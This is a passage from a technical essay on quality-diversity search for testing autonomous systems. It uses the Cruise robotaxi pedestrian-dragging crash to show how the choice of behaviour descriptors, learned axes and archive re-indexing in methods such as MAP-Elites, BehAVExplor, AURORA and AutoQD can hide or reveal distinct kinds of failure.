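| Road user | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Impact speed | 18.6 mph | 18.6 mph |
| Time to collision when she lands in the lane | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Distance driven after the first stop | 20 feet | 0 feet |

The first three features put both crashes in the same cell, however fine the grid. If severity is the impact speed, they also tie, and MAP-Elites keeps whichever it found first. An archive that happened to keep the emergency stop would give no sign that the car sometimes drives on. (The recall offers a real counterpart to the second crash. Cruise states that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. An archive for one software version would not contain both, though.)

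The fourth feature separates them. It is

$$b_4 = \int_{t_s}^{T} v(t)\, dt$$

where v(t) is the car's speed, t_s is the time at which it first stands still after the impact and T is the end of the run. As an axis, this feature would also reward the search for finding crashes after which the car moves, at every impact speed.

It would still mix some causes, because a car that mislocates the impact and a car that does not register it could drive on equally far. A tester could separate these cases by comparing the true point of contact with the one the software recorded. Bhatt and colleagues used a similar axis for the robot that guessed which package a person was heading for. But comparing the points of contact would not identify the wrong map label, because the map did not affect where the software located the impact.

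Another option is to include the harm done after the impact in the severity score. The pull-over would then replace the emergency stop without a new axis, but a worse crash with a different cause could replace the pull-over.

### When the simulation ends at the impact

Adding the fourth axis does not help if every simulated run ends at first contact. The feature is then zero or undefined for every crash, and the two crashes share a cell again. Checking the evaluation log does not help either, because it contains no pull-over. In the Lunar Lander tests, the axes also measured only what happened up to first contact, but the runs continued, so the final states could show something the axes had missed.

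In this exercise, the simulation's limits matter before the choice of axes does. To reproduce this crash, the simulator would have to let runs continue and model a person under the car, the sensors' poor view close to the bumper, and mistakes in the map. The search would also have to be free to make another vehicle knock a pedestrian into the tested car's path. Even then, a missing axis could still hide the pull-over. The public record does not show which of these limits, if any, applied to Cruise's own testing.

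Some of Cruise's early records of the real crash omitted what happened after the collision. Within minutes, the car sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the pull-over. A 45-second video, available later that night, showed both. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, left out the dragging. The instructions asked for details from after the crash, but some employees thought the report had to describe only the collision. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and misjudgement for the way Cruise informed regulators, and did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. Anyone who sorted crashes using those two reports could not have calculated how far the car drove after the collision.

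NHTSA and Cruise also classified the crash differently. NHTSA grouped it with three other incidents in an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians in the road, while Cruise's recall concerned the car's behaviour after a collision. Both classifications fit, because the crash involved separate problems before and after the impact, and fixing one would not fix the other. The recall covered the collision-detection software, and keeping the car still after the impact would not have made it brake any earlier.

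### Grouping runs by the tested car's behaviour

A tester can describe a crash by how the tested car drove instead of by its circumstances. The lane-keeping maps did this with two hand-picked measures, steering and position in the lane. In *BehAVExplor*, Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) used many more measurements and a clustering algorithm to form the groups. They tested Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator.

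1. Record attributes of the car's motion, such as speed and heading, at steps of 0.1 seconds.
2. For each step, take a one-second window and calculate eight statistics for each attribute, such as the mean, the minimum and the variance.
3. Sort all windows into ten clusters of similar driving. Each run becomes a sequence of cluster numbers.
4. Compare the sequence with those of earlier runs that the search has kept.
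5. Store the run as a failure if the car hit another vehicle, touched a forbidden line or did not reach its destination.
6. If the run did not fail, keep it as a parent for new scenarios when its driving is sufficiently new or when it came closer to a failure than its own parent.

The difference between two sequences A and B is

$$d(A, B) = \frac{h(A, B) + \big|\,|A| - |B|\,\big|}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

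where |A| is the length of A and h counts the positions at which the sequences differ, over the length they share. Take the made-up sequences 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3. They differ at one of the first five positions, and the second is three steps longer, so the difference is (1 + 3)/8 = 0.5. The tool counts driving as new when the difference from every earlier sequence exceeds 0.4.

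The search also gives each parent a score, called its energy, which rises when the parent's offspring fail. It selects high-energy parents more often and changes them only slightly. For low-energy parents, it gives some of the other vehicles entirely new routes.

Cheng and colleagues ran the tool on four driving tasks, five times each for 12 hours. To measure variety, they then sorted the failures by hand into types, by what the car did and why it failed. They also ran a version that ignored whether the driving was new. The averages per run were as follows.

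| Task | Failures, seeking new driving | Failures, without | Types, seeking new driving | Types, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight at a junction | 63.6 | 68.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Turning left at a junction | 78.0 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Following a lane | 50.2 | 58.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Changing lanes | 51.6 | 66.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

(The paper prints 61.6 for the first figure on changing lanes, but its three components add up to 51.6.)

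Without the reward for new driving, the search found more failures but fewer types of failure in all four tasks. Random testing found only 16 to about 39 failures that broke the same rules in each task, but they covered slightly more types than the search did without the reward. A tester who judged the tools by failure count would have chosen the one that found the fewest types in these tasks.

Over all the runs, the full tool found 16 types, compared with 12 for the best existing tool and 10 for random testing. In one type, Apollo treated a slow vehicle as stationary and drove into it. In another, it did not allow for a turning school bus swinging into the next lane. Counting these types is a fairer test than counting filled cells on a tool's own axes, because the types were not the tool's clusters. But Cheng and colleagues did the sorting themselves, partly by the car's behaviour, which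 their tool varies, so the comparison may still favour the tool.

The oracle's three rules were fixed from the start, but when the researchers later examined the failures, they found eight types of collision, four of touching a line and four of not reaching the destination. An archive with the broken rule as its only axis would have kept at most three of these 16 types. Adding the driving task as a second axis would have given it 12 cells, so at least four types would still have been missing.

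Learned groups also depend on the tester's choices. When the researchers varied the length of the window for the task of going straight at a junction, they found 5 types with one time step, 7 with five steps, 10 with ten and 8 with fifteen. A single step records the car's speed but not whether it is overtaking.

### Whether this method could have found the dragging

As Cheng and colleagues set it up, BehAVExplor could not have reproduced the San Francisco crash. The other road users in its tests were all vehicles, with no pedestrians. Because the simulator's laser data arrived late, the researchers also gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, so Apollo could not have misjudged a position for lack of a clear view.

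The paper does not specify whether a run continues after a collision. Runs seem to continue after the car touches a forbidden line, since one type of failure is a car that keeps driving on the line after a turn. Even if runs also continue after collisions, the search does little to explore what follows. The tool stores every failed run, so it would keep both a run where the car makes an emergency stop after a collision and one where it pulls over. But it looks for new driving behavior only among runs that did not fail, and it never uses failed runs as parents.

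A tester could sort the stored failures afterwards with the same measure of difference, but a short pull-over might not stand out. The pull-over in the real crash lasted seven seconds. About 19 seconds passed between the green light and the robotaxi's final stop, and the windows that overlap the pull-over make up about 42% of that time. Even if each of those windows fell in a different cluster from its counterpart in the emergency stop, the difference would only just exceed 0.4. In a one-minute run, it would be at most 0.13. The pull-over would stand out if the tester compared only the driving after the impact, but the tester would first have to suspect that something important can happen then.

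## Robots that learn their own descriptors

A tester who doesn't know which part of a run matters could record everything the sensors measure and let the search algorithm learn how runs differ. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced an algorithm that does this for robots, AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities), which learns its descriptors while it searches. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) tested a revised version on three simulated robots and compared it with searches that used hand-written descriptors.

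AURORA searches for skills rather than failures. It collects controllers, which are sets of numbers that determine how a robot moves, and among similar controllers it favors the one with the better score. A tester would replace that score with the severity of the failure, and the axes would limit the search in the same way.

### The search loop

1. Select stored controllers and mutate them, as in MAP-Elites.
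2. Run each new controller and record its score and its sensor data, such as a picture or the path of an object.
3. Compress the sensor data to a few numbers with an encoder, the first half of an autoencoder. These numbers are the descriptors.
4. Store the controller if its descriptors are far enough from those of every stored controller. Otherwise it has to compete with its nearest neighbour.
5. From time to time, retrain the encoder on the sensor data of all the stored controllers.
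6. Recompute every stored controller's descriptors with the retrained encoder.

The encoder is retrained at increasingly long intervals (iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on) because it has the most to learn early in the search.

Learned axes have no fixed range, so AURORA uses a minimum distance d between stored controllers instead of a grid. If the archive holds n controllers and the target is N, each iteration changes the distance to

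$$d \leftarrow d\,\bigl(1 + K(n - N)\bigr)$$

where K is 0.000005. With 12,000 controllers and a target of 10,000, d grows by 1% per iteration, which makes it harder for new controllers to get in. Every ten iterations, the algorithm empties the archive and refills it using the current distance.

Recomputing the descriptors lets a difference that the archive once ignored count later, but it can also remove distinctions. Cully reports that controllers that used to look different often look similar after retraining. The archive keeps only the best of them, so it shrinks before it grows again. In a failure search, this would be collapse halfway through, and the loss would be permanent without a saved evaluation log. The encoder also learns only from stored runs, so a failure that the archive discarded early cannot contribute to its training.

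### Many paths to one spot

In the air-hockey task, a robot arm with four joints pushes a puck, which can bounce off the four walls of the table. A controller consists of eight numbers, which are the angles of the joints before and after the push. Controllers that move the joints gently score better.

The hand-written descriptor is the puck's final position. A puck that glides straight into a corner and one that hits three walls on the way have the same descriptor, so the search treats them as the same behaviour. AURORA's encoder instead receives 50 successive positions of the puck, a total of 100 numbers.

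To measure what the hand-written descriptor misses, Grillotti and Cully divided the table into 10 × 10 cells and gave each cell c a diversity score,

$$D(c) = \frac{\text{number of cells crossed by at least one path ending in } c}{100}$$

Suppose two paths end in the same cell. One crosses 6 cells and the other 14, and they share 3, so together they cross 17 different cells and the score is 0.17. With the shorter path alone, the score would be 0.06.

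AURORA had the higher average score (p < 0.000002), and most individual cells also seemed to score higher. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list their values. With 20 runs of each method, a p-value this small means that AURORA scored higher in at least about nine out of ten pairings of an AURORA run with a baseline run. The advantage was therefore very consistent, but the p-value doesn't measure its size.

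The baseline kept more than one path to each spot, for the same reason as the maze archives of Vassiliades and colleagues. Its target was 10,000 controllers, so roughly 100 paths ended in each of the 100 cells, at slightly different points.

The 2019 version of AURORA did not have this advantage. On the same task, Cully found no significant difference between the autoencoder and the hand-written descriptor (p = 0.561). A version using principal component analysis did slightly better than both. The 2019 encoders produced two descriptors, while the 2021 default was ten. In 2019 all controllers also had the same score, so nothing in the hand-written archive favored gentle pushes over complicated ones. Either change could explain the different results, and neither study tests them separately.

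AURORA found more varied behaviours, but the hand-written descriptor produced better scores when Grillotti and Cully sorted both archives by final position (p < 0.000002). This is presumably because AURORA had to divide its search among more kinds of behaviour. A failure search with learned axes might likewise find milder failures in the cells that a tester already cares about.

### The maze and the six-legged robot

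In the other two tasks, the encoder received a single colour picture taken from above at the end of the run. The hand-written descriptor was again a final position.

| Task | Encoder receives | Coverage of final positions | Variety beyond final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air hockey | Path of the puck | Close to hand-written | More varied paths |
| Maze | Final picture | Close to hand-written | None to find in the picture |
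| Six-legged robot | Final picture | Close to hand-written | More varied body angles |

Only the robot's position varies in the picture of the maze, so hand-written descriptors did as well there as learned ones. The result is still useful because AURORA covered the maze even though no one had specified position as a descriptor.

The picture of the six-legged robot also shows how its body is tilted. Grillotti and Cully divided the possible tilts into a 16 × 16 grid and found that AURORA covered more of the grid than the baseline when AURORA had more than two descriptors (p < 0.002). In some runs, AURORA found ways to roll the robot onto its back.

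With only two descriptors, AURORA found fewer tilts than it did with more, but it still reached a wide range of positions. Someone who checked coverage of positions alone would not have noticed the loss. (On that measure the clear winner for this robot was Novelty Search with the hand-written descriptor.)

### What recordings and encoders leave out

AURORA does not remove all of the tester's choices, because somebody still decides what to record. Grillotti and Cully (2022) concede in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* that the earlier pictures contained a good deal of prior knowledge, since a person had chosen the camera angle and decided that only the end of the run counted.

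They therefore gave the encoder the six-legged robot's whole movement, recorded ten times a second for three seconds as twelve joint angles and six numbers for the body's position and rotation. They compared AURORA with three searches that used hand-written descriptors, each designed for one task: reaching different positions, walking forward in different ways, and rolling onto the back.

The search designed for each task covered the most on that task's axes, and AURORA covered at least as much there as the searches designed for the other tasks. The searches for positions and for forward walking found no ways to roll onto the back, while AURORA found some. So a tester who knows the right axis should use it, and learned axes are worth adding to capture differences that nobody thought of.

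The same paper gives a formula for what an encoder leaves out. Let s be the full recording of a run and b its descriptors. Entropy H measures variety in bits, and because b is computed from s,

$$H(s) = H(b) + H(s \mid b)$$

The last term is the variety that remains among runs with the same descriptors. Eight equally common kinds of run have an entropy of 3 bits. A descriptor that sorts them into two groups of four captures 1 bit and leaves 2. The search increases H(b), and retraining the encoder is meant to reduce the last term. Neither step helps find a difference that the sensors never recorded, since that difference is not part of s.

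More data doesn't guarantee a better result either. The researchers also tried the average of each of the 18 measurements as a descriptor. AURORA covered as much or more in all three tasks, probably in part because an average loses the order of events.

A tester could avoid both sensors and encoders by using a controller's own settings as the descriptors. Cully tried this in a simple throwing task where two numbers fully describe every possible path. He measured how far each archive's distribution of paths was from a reference, where 0 means no difference. The controller settings scored 0.69, compared with 0.10 for the autoencoder and about 0.05 for principal component analysis. All three archives reached every region, but the one built from controller settings covered some regions far more densely than others.

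Like features extracted from images, learned axes are also hard to read, and they can depend on the order of a search's discoveries. The two-descriptor version of AURORA placed some controllers far apart even though they finished close together in the maze. When Grillotti and Cully trained a new encoder from scratch on the same archive, the map became much more orderly. Two searches of the same robot can therefore produce different axes, which would make it hard to compare failure maps from before and after a software update.

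The autoencoder does provide one warning sign, because a large error in rebuilding a run's sensor data means that the descriptors have missed something about that run. A tester could replay the runs with the largest errors to look for missing axes. AURORA can also favour such runs as parents, which raised coverage early in the search on both the maze and the six-legged robot tasks. But coverage for the six-legged robot fell again after 5,000 iterations. The researchers suspect that the archive had filled up with odd runs that made the encoder worse.

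### Bringing the task back in

An encoder cannot distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. If a robot's free arm swings in many harmless ways, AURORA may fill its archive with them. Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* that AURORA uses limited archive space on irrelevant behaviours as well as relevant ones. Their extension, RUDA, uses a task to determine where the archive should be more detailed.

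Every ten iterations, a program tries to solve the task with the stored controllers and records which ones it used. If the task is walking forward, for example, it picks the ten that got furthest. RUDA keeps up to 200 of these useful controllers in a separate list. It gives each new controller a relevance r, which is 1 divided by the controller's average distance from the 15 nearest controllers on that list. It then multiplies the new controller's distances from the stored controllers by r.

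Suppose two new controllers are each 0.1 away from their nearest stored neighbour, and the archive accepts only controllers whose adjusted distance is more than 0.1. The first has an average distance of 0.5 from the useful controllers, which gives it a relevance of 2 and an adjusted distance of 0.2, so the archive accepts it. The second has an average distance of 4, which gives it a relevance of 0.25 and an adjusted distance of 0.025, so the archive rejects it.

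RUDA did better than AURORA at reaching goals (p < 0.002), though hand-written descriptors did best. The controllers in its archives were also better on average at walking forward and rolling onto the back. In the walking task, however, RUDA found fewer ways of moving than AURORA overall. It found more only among controllers that covered at least 1.4 metres in three seconds.

For testing, the list could hold severe failures, which would make the archive more detailed around them. That would help a team understand failures it has already found. But it would also favour new runs that resemble those failures, bringing back some of the bias that learned descriptors are meant to reduce.

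### Descriptors from everything a policy does

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a mathematical description of behaviour instead of an autoencoder. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state, and its occupancy measure records how often it takes action a in state s:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

Here γ is 0.999, so later moments count slightly less. Under standard assumptions, including that the state contains everything relevant, two different policies never have the same occupancy measure. In principle, then, the occupancy measure describes the behaviour completely. AutoQD loses information when it shortens this description.

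1. Run the policy five times and record every state and action.
2. Turn each pair of state and action into 100 numbers with randomly chosen cosine functions, and average them over the runs. Policies that do similar things in similar states get similar averages.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the averages of all stored policies, giving better policies more weight, and keep four directions as axes.
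4. Continue the search with these axes, and recompute them at iterations 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 out of 500.

The researchers compared AutoQD with AURORA and with hand-written descriptors on six simulated robots. For all but the Swimmer, the hand-written descriptors were how often each foot touched the ground. In the table, "filled cells" means cells in a grid with the hand-written axes, whichever method produced the policies. "Distinct behaviours" is the Vendi score, which is one for ten identical policies and ten for ten entirely dissimilar ones.

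| Robot | Filled cells, AutoQD | Filled cells, hand-written | Distinct behaviours, AutoQD | Distinct behaviours, hand-written | Distinct behaviours, AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,046 | 918 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 238 | 94 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 12 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 1,325 | 464 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 157 | 91 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| Bipedal Walker | 332 | 89 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

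AutoQD filled more cells than the search with hand-written descriptors in all six tasks, even though cells were counted on a grid that used the hand-written descriptors as its axes. But the comparison was uneven. The archives had ten intervals per axis, so with one axis per foot, the hand-written archive would have had only 10 cells for the one-legged Hopper and 100 for each two-legged robot, while AutoQD's four axes gave it 10,000. The hand-written archive filled nearly all its cells and had little room for more policies. The four-legged Ant is a fairer test because both archives had four axes, and AutoQD still filled more than twice as many cells.

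The count of distinct behaviours has a different bias, because it compares policies by much the same method that AutoQD uses to build its axes. Each figure averages only three runs. AutoQD came first on every robot except HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the differences are within the margin of error.

Many of the HalfCheetah policies slid along with small, rapid leg movements. On Walker2d, most policies relied on the joints at the feet, and none seemed to have learned to take large steps with the whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search found these stable movements early and that four axes could capture only variations of them. If so, the search created a blind spot that no person had chosen. The axes came from policies that mainly moved their feet, so new policies had to move their feet differently to count as new. Giving better policies more weight does not seem to be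 the cause, since turning off this weighting on Walker2d made no significant difference.

AutoQD's axes are no easier to interpret than AURORA's. To describe what AutoQD had found, the researchers took the best 20% of policies for each robot, selected ten that were far apart on the learned axes, and watched them move. A tester could choose failures for review this way, but the selection would not include two failures that the axes place close together.

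They also changed the friction and the robot's mass for Bipedal Walker and checked how well the best policy in each archive coped. AutoQD came first, with a total of 1,430 across the friction settings, compared with 1,309 for AURORA and 30 for hand-written descriptors. The score of 30 is weak evidence about descriptors, because the search that used hand-written ones had not found a good policy even under normal conditions, where its best return was 7, compared with 239 for AutoQD.

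### When the choice of descriptors hardly mattered

In an older experiment on coping with change, descriptors made much less difference. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a real six-legged robot for damage. The archive held about 13,000 gaits, and its axes were the share of time each leg touched the ground. After damage, the robot tried a promising gait from the archive, measured its speed and updated its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90% of the best speed it still predicted for any other.

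| Condition | Ordinary gait | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials. Cully and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the real robot with different descriptors, based on the orientation of its body. In a simulation in which the robot lost each leg in turn, they tried several more sets, including six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63. With every set, the robot reached a median speed above 0.20 m/s within 17 trials. Choosing descriptors that suited the robot, such as those based on leg contact, still helped, but a poor choice did not prevent recovery.

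This is good evidence that an archive can be useful without the right axes. But recovering from an injury requires less of an archive than testing does. If only 1% of the 13,000 gaits still work after an injury, the robot has 130 to choose from and needs just one. A tester needs an example of every important kind of failure, and a hundred examples of one kind don't make up for missing another.

The random sets also depended on human judgement, because researchers had written all 63 descriptors on the list. If a failure showed up on only one of them, a random draw of six would include that descriptor less than 10% of the time.

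## Robot swarms, several descriptor sets and re-indexed archives

Cully and colleagues judged descriptor sets by how well one damaged robot recovered. Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *QED*, ran a similar test on simulated swarms of ten wheeled robots. They also re-indexed archives built on four descriptor sets by placing their contents in one common grid.

All ten robots in a swarm ran copies of the same small neural network. The swarm's task was to gather in one place, spread out, move as a flock, patrol an arena or patrol along its walls. For each task, the researchers ran MAP-Elites with each of the four descriptor sets, and every archive had 4,096 cells.

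| Descriptor set | What it records | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | How evenly the robots visited the arena, how far they stayed from its centre and how many places they reached | 3 numbers |
| Task-derived (SDBC) | Averages and variation of speeds and of distances between robots and to the walls | 10 numbers |
| Generic (SPIRIT) | How likely a robot is to choose each of 16 wheel movements in each of 64 sensor states | 1,024 numbers |
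| Environment (QED) | The conditions in which the swarm was evaluated | 6 settings |

The environment set works differently from the other three. Its six settings are the robots' top speed, the number of robots, the size of the arena, the number of obstacles and the ranges of two sensors. Each has four possible values, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The program picks a random combination for each new controller, evaluates the controller in that environment and files it under that combination. The archive therefore keeps the best controller for each environment, even if they all move the same way.

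### Filing four archives in one grid

The number of filled cells can't be compared directly across the four archives, because each has its own axes. Bossens and Tarapore therefore projected all four archives into the space of the generic set.

1. Take an elite from any of the archives and run it again in the normal environment, with ten robots in an empty arena of 4 by 4 metres.
2. Compute its 1,024 generic descriptors from this new run.
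3. File it in the nearest of 4,096 cells.
4. If two elites land in the same cell, keep only the better one.

The last step applies the ordinary MAP-Elites rule again, so elites from separate cells of the original archive can land in the same cell after projection, where only the best is kept. Many elites were lost this way.

| Descriptor set | Filled cells in its own archive | Filled cells after projection | Elites per filled cell |
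|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 1,091 | 55 | 20 |
| Task-derived | 130 | 26 | 5 |
| Generic | 127 | 51 | 2.5 |
| Environment | 4,094 | 49 | 84 |

The figures after projection are cell counts, not percentages, so even the hand-written set filled only 1.3% of the common grid. The differences between 55, 51 and 49 are well within the variation between archives.

The search was almost certain to fill the environment set's 4,094 cells, because it assigned each of its about 2.4 million evaluations to a random cell, an average of nearly 600 per cell. The set's coverage showed that the search had tried all the environments, and the projection showed that trying them all had not produced more kinds of behaviour than the hand-written or generic set.

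The generic archive also shrank, from 127 cells to 51, even when projected onto its own descriptors. The paper does not discuss this. A likely reason is that robots start from random positions, so a replay gives slightly different descriptors from the original run. Some elites may have reached their cells through an unusual set of starts, then moved to more crowded cells on replay. A tester who replays failures from a noisy simulator can expect the archive to shrink in the same way, and some of the replays may not fail at all.

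Bossens and Tarapore also measured how far apart the filled cells were. For two controllers with action probabilities p₁ and p₂, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{s}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{a}\min\{p_1(a \mid s),\; p_2(a \mid s)\}\Bigr)$$

where s runs over the 64 sensor states and a over the 16 actions. The inner sum is the overlap between the two controllers in one state. If two controllers never choose the same action in 16 of the states and behave identically in the other 48, their distance is 16/64 = 0.25.

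The average distance was between 0.60 and 0.62 for all four descriptor sets, although the task-derived set had only half as many filled cells as the others. An average distance doesn't show how many kinds of behaviour there are, since three behaviours that are all 0.6 apart score the same as fifty. The distance also treats a sensor state that never occurred as if the robot chose among all 16 actions equally often in that state, so two swarms can look far apart merely because they encountered different situations.

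### Recovery from faults

For the recovery test, the researchers gave each robot either no fault or a random one, such as a wheel running at half speed or a sensor returning random readings. They drew 250 combinations of faults and applied them to all five tasks. For each combination, they looked for the archived controller that coped best and assumed a real swarm could find it without using any time or resources.

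They call the change in performance after recovery resilience:

$$R = \frac{\text{best score with the faults} - \text{best score without them}}{\text{best score without them}}$$

| Descriptor set | Median loss before recovery | Median loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 25% | 12% |
| Task-derived | 24% | 11% |
| Generic | 25% | 12% |
| Environment | 23% | 8% |

The number of filled cells in the common grid did not predict these results. The task-derived archives filled the fewest cells but recovered about as well as the hand-written and generic ones. The environment archives had no advantage in the common grid but lost the least.

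The environment set's lead is smaller than it looks, because R depends on how well the swarm performed initially. In the spreading-out task, the environment set's best controllers started at 84% of the highest score found, lost 8% of their own score and ended at 77%. The hand-written set's best controllers started at 98%, lost 11% and ended at 87%. Across the tasks, the environment set scored higher after recovery in 9 of 15 comparisons with the other sets, but not all nine differences were statistically significant.

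After severe faults, the environment archive's best controllers often behaved very differently from its best controller for a healthy swarm, which was mostly not true of the other archives. In one recorded example, robots with a bad wheel circled on the spot. In swarms from the other archives, these robots obstructed the others, and performance fell by 7 to 8%. In the swarm from the environment archive, performance fell by only 2%, as the healthy robots kept close to the walls and avoided the faulty ones. Bossens and Tarapore think this controller learned to avoid other robots because it had evolved among more and faster robots.

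Such a difference can be hard to see in the common grid because every replay for that grid used ten healthy robots in an empty arena. Two controllers may act alike under those conditions but differently in a crowd. A common grid makes archives comparable, but it also leaves some dimensions unmeasured.

The hand-written set did comparatively badly at patrolling. One of its axes counted the places the robots visited, which is nearly what the patrolling score measures. Much of the variety in that archive was therefore in how well the swarm patrolled, and the researchers cautiously advise against axes so close to the score. The lane-keeping maps had a similar axis, the car's average distance from the middle of the lane.

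### What re-indexing can recover

Bossens and Tarapore re-indexed archives, so they could refile only elites. If A is the set of elites and b′ computes the new descriptors, the new elite of cell c is

$$E'(c) = \arg\max_{x \in A,\; b'(x) = c} f(x)$$

Replacing A with the evaluation log L gives the result of re-indexing the log. Every elite is also in the log, so this fills at least as many cells as re-indexing A, and the worst failure in each cell is at least as severe.

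The difference can be large. Suppose a search does 10,000 runs, four in each cell of a 2,500-cell grid, and every run fails. Fault A causes 9,800 of the failures and fault B causes the other 200. A third fault, C, appears only on wet roads, which the search never simulated.

| Fault | Failures in the archive | Failures in the log |
|---|---|---|
| B, if it is as severe as A on average | About 50 | 200 |
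| B, if it is always milder than A | Almost certainly none | 200 |
| C | None | None |

Now the tester adds an axis that separates A from B, which doubles the grid to 5,000 cells. If B is always milder than A, refiling the archive adds nothing, but refiling the log puts failures caused by B in about 194 cells. Neither step helps with C, which needs new runs.

Even the log is a skewed sample of the failures caused by B. When B is always milder, its runs never stayed in the archive once A had produced a failure in the same cell, so they had few chances to become parents. The search found most of the 200 by accident while it was concentrating on A. The tester could continue the search from the refiled archive, where failures caused by B can become parents.

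How much a tester can refile depends on what the search saved.

| What was saved | What can be refiled | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The archive | The elites | Replaying them, unless their recordings were kept |
| A log of scenario settings | Every run that a replay reproduces | Simulating all runs again |
| A log with raw recordings | Every run, under any descriptor the recordings allow | Calculation only |

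A log that contains only the old descriptors and the severity is nearly useless for re-indexing. Raw recordings are often small enough to keep. If a run lasts 30 seconds and the simulator saves 100 measurements ten times a second, at 4 bytes each, a run takes 120 kilobytes and 10,000 runs take 1.2 gigabytes. But a recording can't later show that a joint was near its limit if it contains only positions, or what a car did after the first impact if it stops there.

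Simulating everything again may also be quick. For the joystick arm, Fontaine and Nikolaidis needed about 20 minutes to run 10,000 scenarios on a machine that ran 100 at once. But a swarm archive took between 300 and 900 hours on 40 processor cores. When Bossens and Tarapore re-evaluated their elites, computing time limited them to 10 trials per controller instead of the original 50.

New descriptors cannot reveal a kind of swarm that was never logged. No archive helped the flocks much, and after recovery they reached only 17 to 24% of the best known score. Because all robots shared one controller, a robot with a weak left wheel and one with a weak right wheel could not each correct for its own fault. The researchers recommend separate controllers for such tasks, but no log contained a swarm that had them.

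### Filing another algorithm's runs

A tester can also build an archive from the runs of a search that did not use one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did this for random search and CMA-ES, and they call the result a pseudo-archive. It had no influence on either search.

*Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) uses the same technique for an algorithm that maintains a population without a grid. After each batch, a program copies the solutions into the grid of a competing algorithm, purely to compute a score.

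A pseudo-archive favours the method that searched along its axes, as DeepHyperion's comparison with other tools did. Examining the contents of both archives in another way makes the comparison more informative. *EliteReplay* (2026) did this with solutions for training language models. MAP-Elites started with sampled solutions in 1,132 cells and had filled 2,708 cells after eight rounds of mutation. The comparison archive came from independent samples for the same 1,000 questions, and each method had 72,000 attempts. The researchers then drew pairs of solutions to the same question and compared the structure of their code. The two solutions used different strategies in 66.2% of pairs from MAP-Elites and 45.5% from independent sampling. This comparison covers only the 547 questions for which both archives held at least two solutions.

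In testing, a team could also use a pseudo-archive to check for collapse. It could take failures found by another tool, or recorded in real use, and file them in its own grid. If one lands in an occupied cell, someone can compare its cause with that of the elite. If the causes differ, the axes don't separate them. The team can use this comparison to look for missing axes, whereas counting filled cells would only let it rank the tools.

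### Several descriptor sets in one effort

Re-indexing applies new descriptors after a search. A descriptor ensemble applies several during testing, which also steers the search toward varying them. Putting them all into one grid is impractical, since ten descriptors with 25 intervals each would give 25¹⁰ cells, or about 95 trillion.

Testers can avoid this by keeping a separate archive for each pair of axes. With k descriptors there are

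$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 45 for ten descriptors. At 625 cells each, the 45 archives have 28,125 cells in total. The cost lies mainly in the runs. If each archive gets its own search of 10,000 runs, the effort takes 450,000 runs. For a system as quick to simulate as the joystick arm, that is about 15 hours. One search could instead offer each of its 10,000 runs to all 45 archives, which adds only some calculation, though each archive then gets less of the search's attention.

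A team that lacks the resources for 45 archives could use five, with each descriptor serving as an axis in exactly one of them. The team would miss patterns that appear only when two descriptors from different pairs are on the same map.

Even maps of all 45 pairs of descriptors can fail to show a pattern that involves three. Suppose the descriptors for the joystick arm included the distances from its base to bottle A, from its base to bottle B, and between the bottles. If these are 60, 70 and 10 centimetres, the bottles must be in line with the base, because 60 + 10 = 70. No two of the distances are enough to establish this. If B is 70 centimetres from the base and the bottles are 10 centimetres apart, for instance, A could be anywhere from 60 to 80 centimetres from the base. The archives might well keep some failures with aligned bottles, but no map would group them in a separate region.

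### Averaging or switching

Another way to combine descriptor sets is to compute the distance between two runs under each one and average the results. Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, compared this with switching randomly between distances during the search, at a frequency the user chooses. They used five distances on two tasks, making a robot collect balls and making a six-legged robot walk.

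Using several distances performed better than using one, and nobody had to work out beforehand which one suited the task. Switching between distances performed better than averaging them and took less computation, since averaging requires computing all five in every generation.

Averaging may do worse because it dilutes differences. If two runs are 1 apart under one distance and identical under the other four, their average distance is only 0.2. With switching, the search uses the full difference whenever that distance is active. This explanation is a guess, but it matters for failure testing, where only one of many distances might separate two faults.

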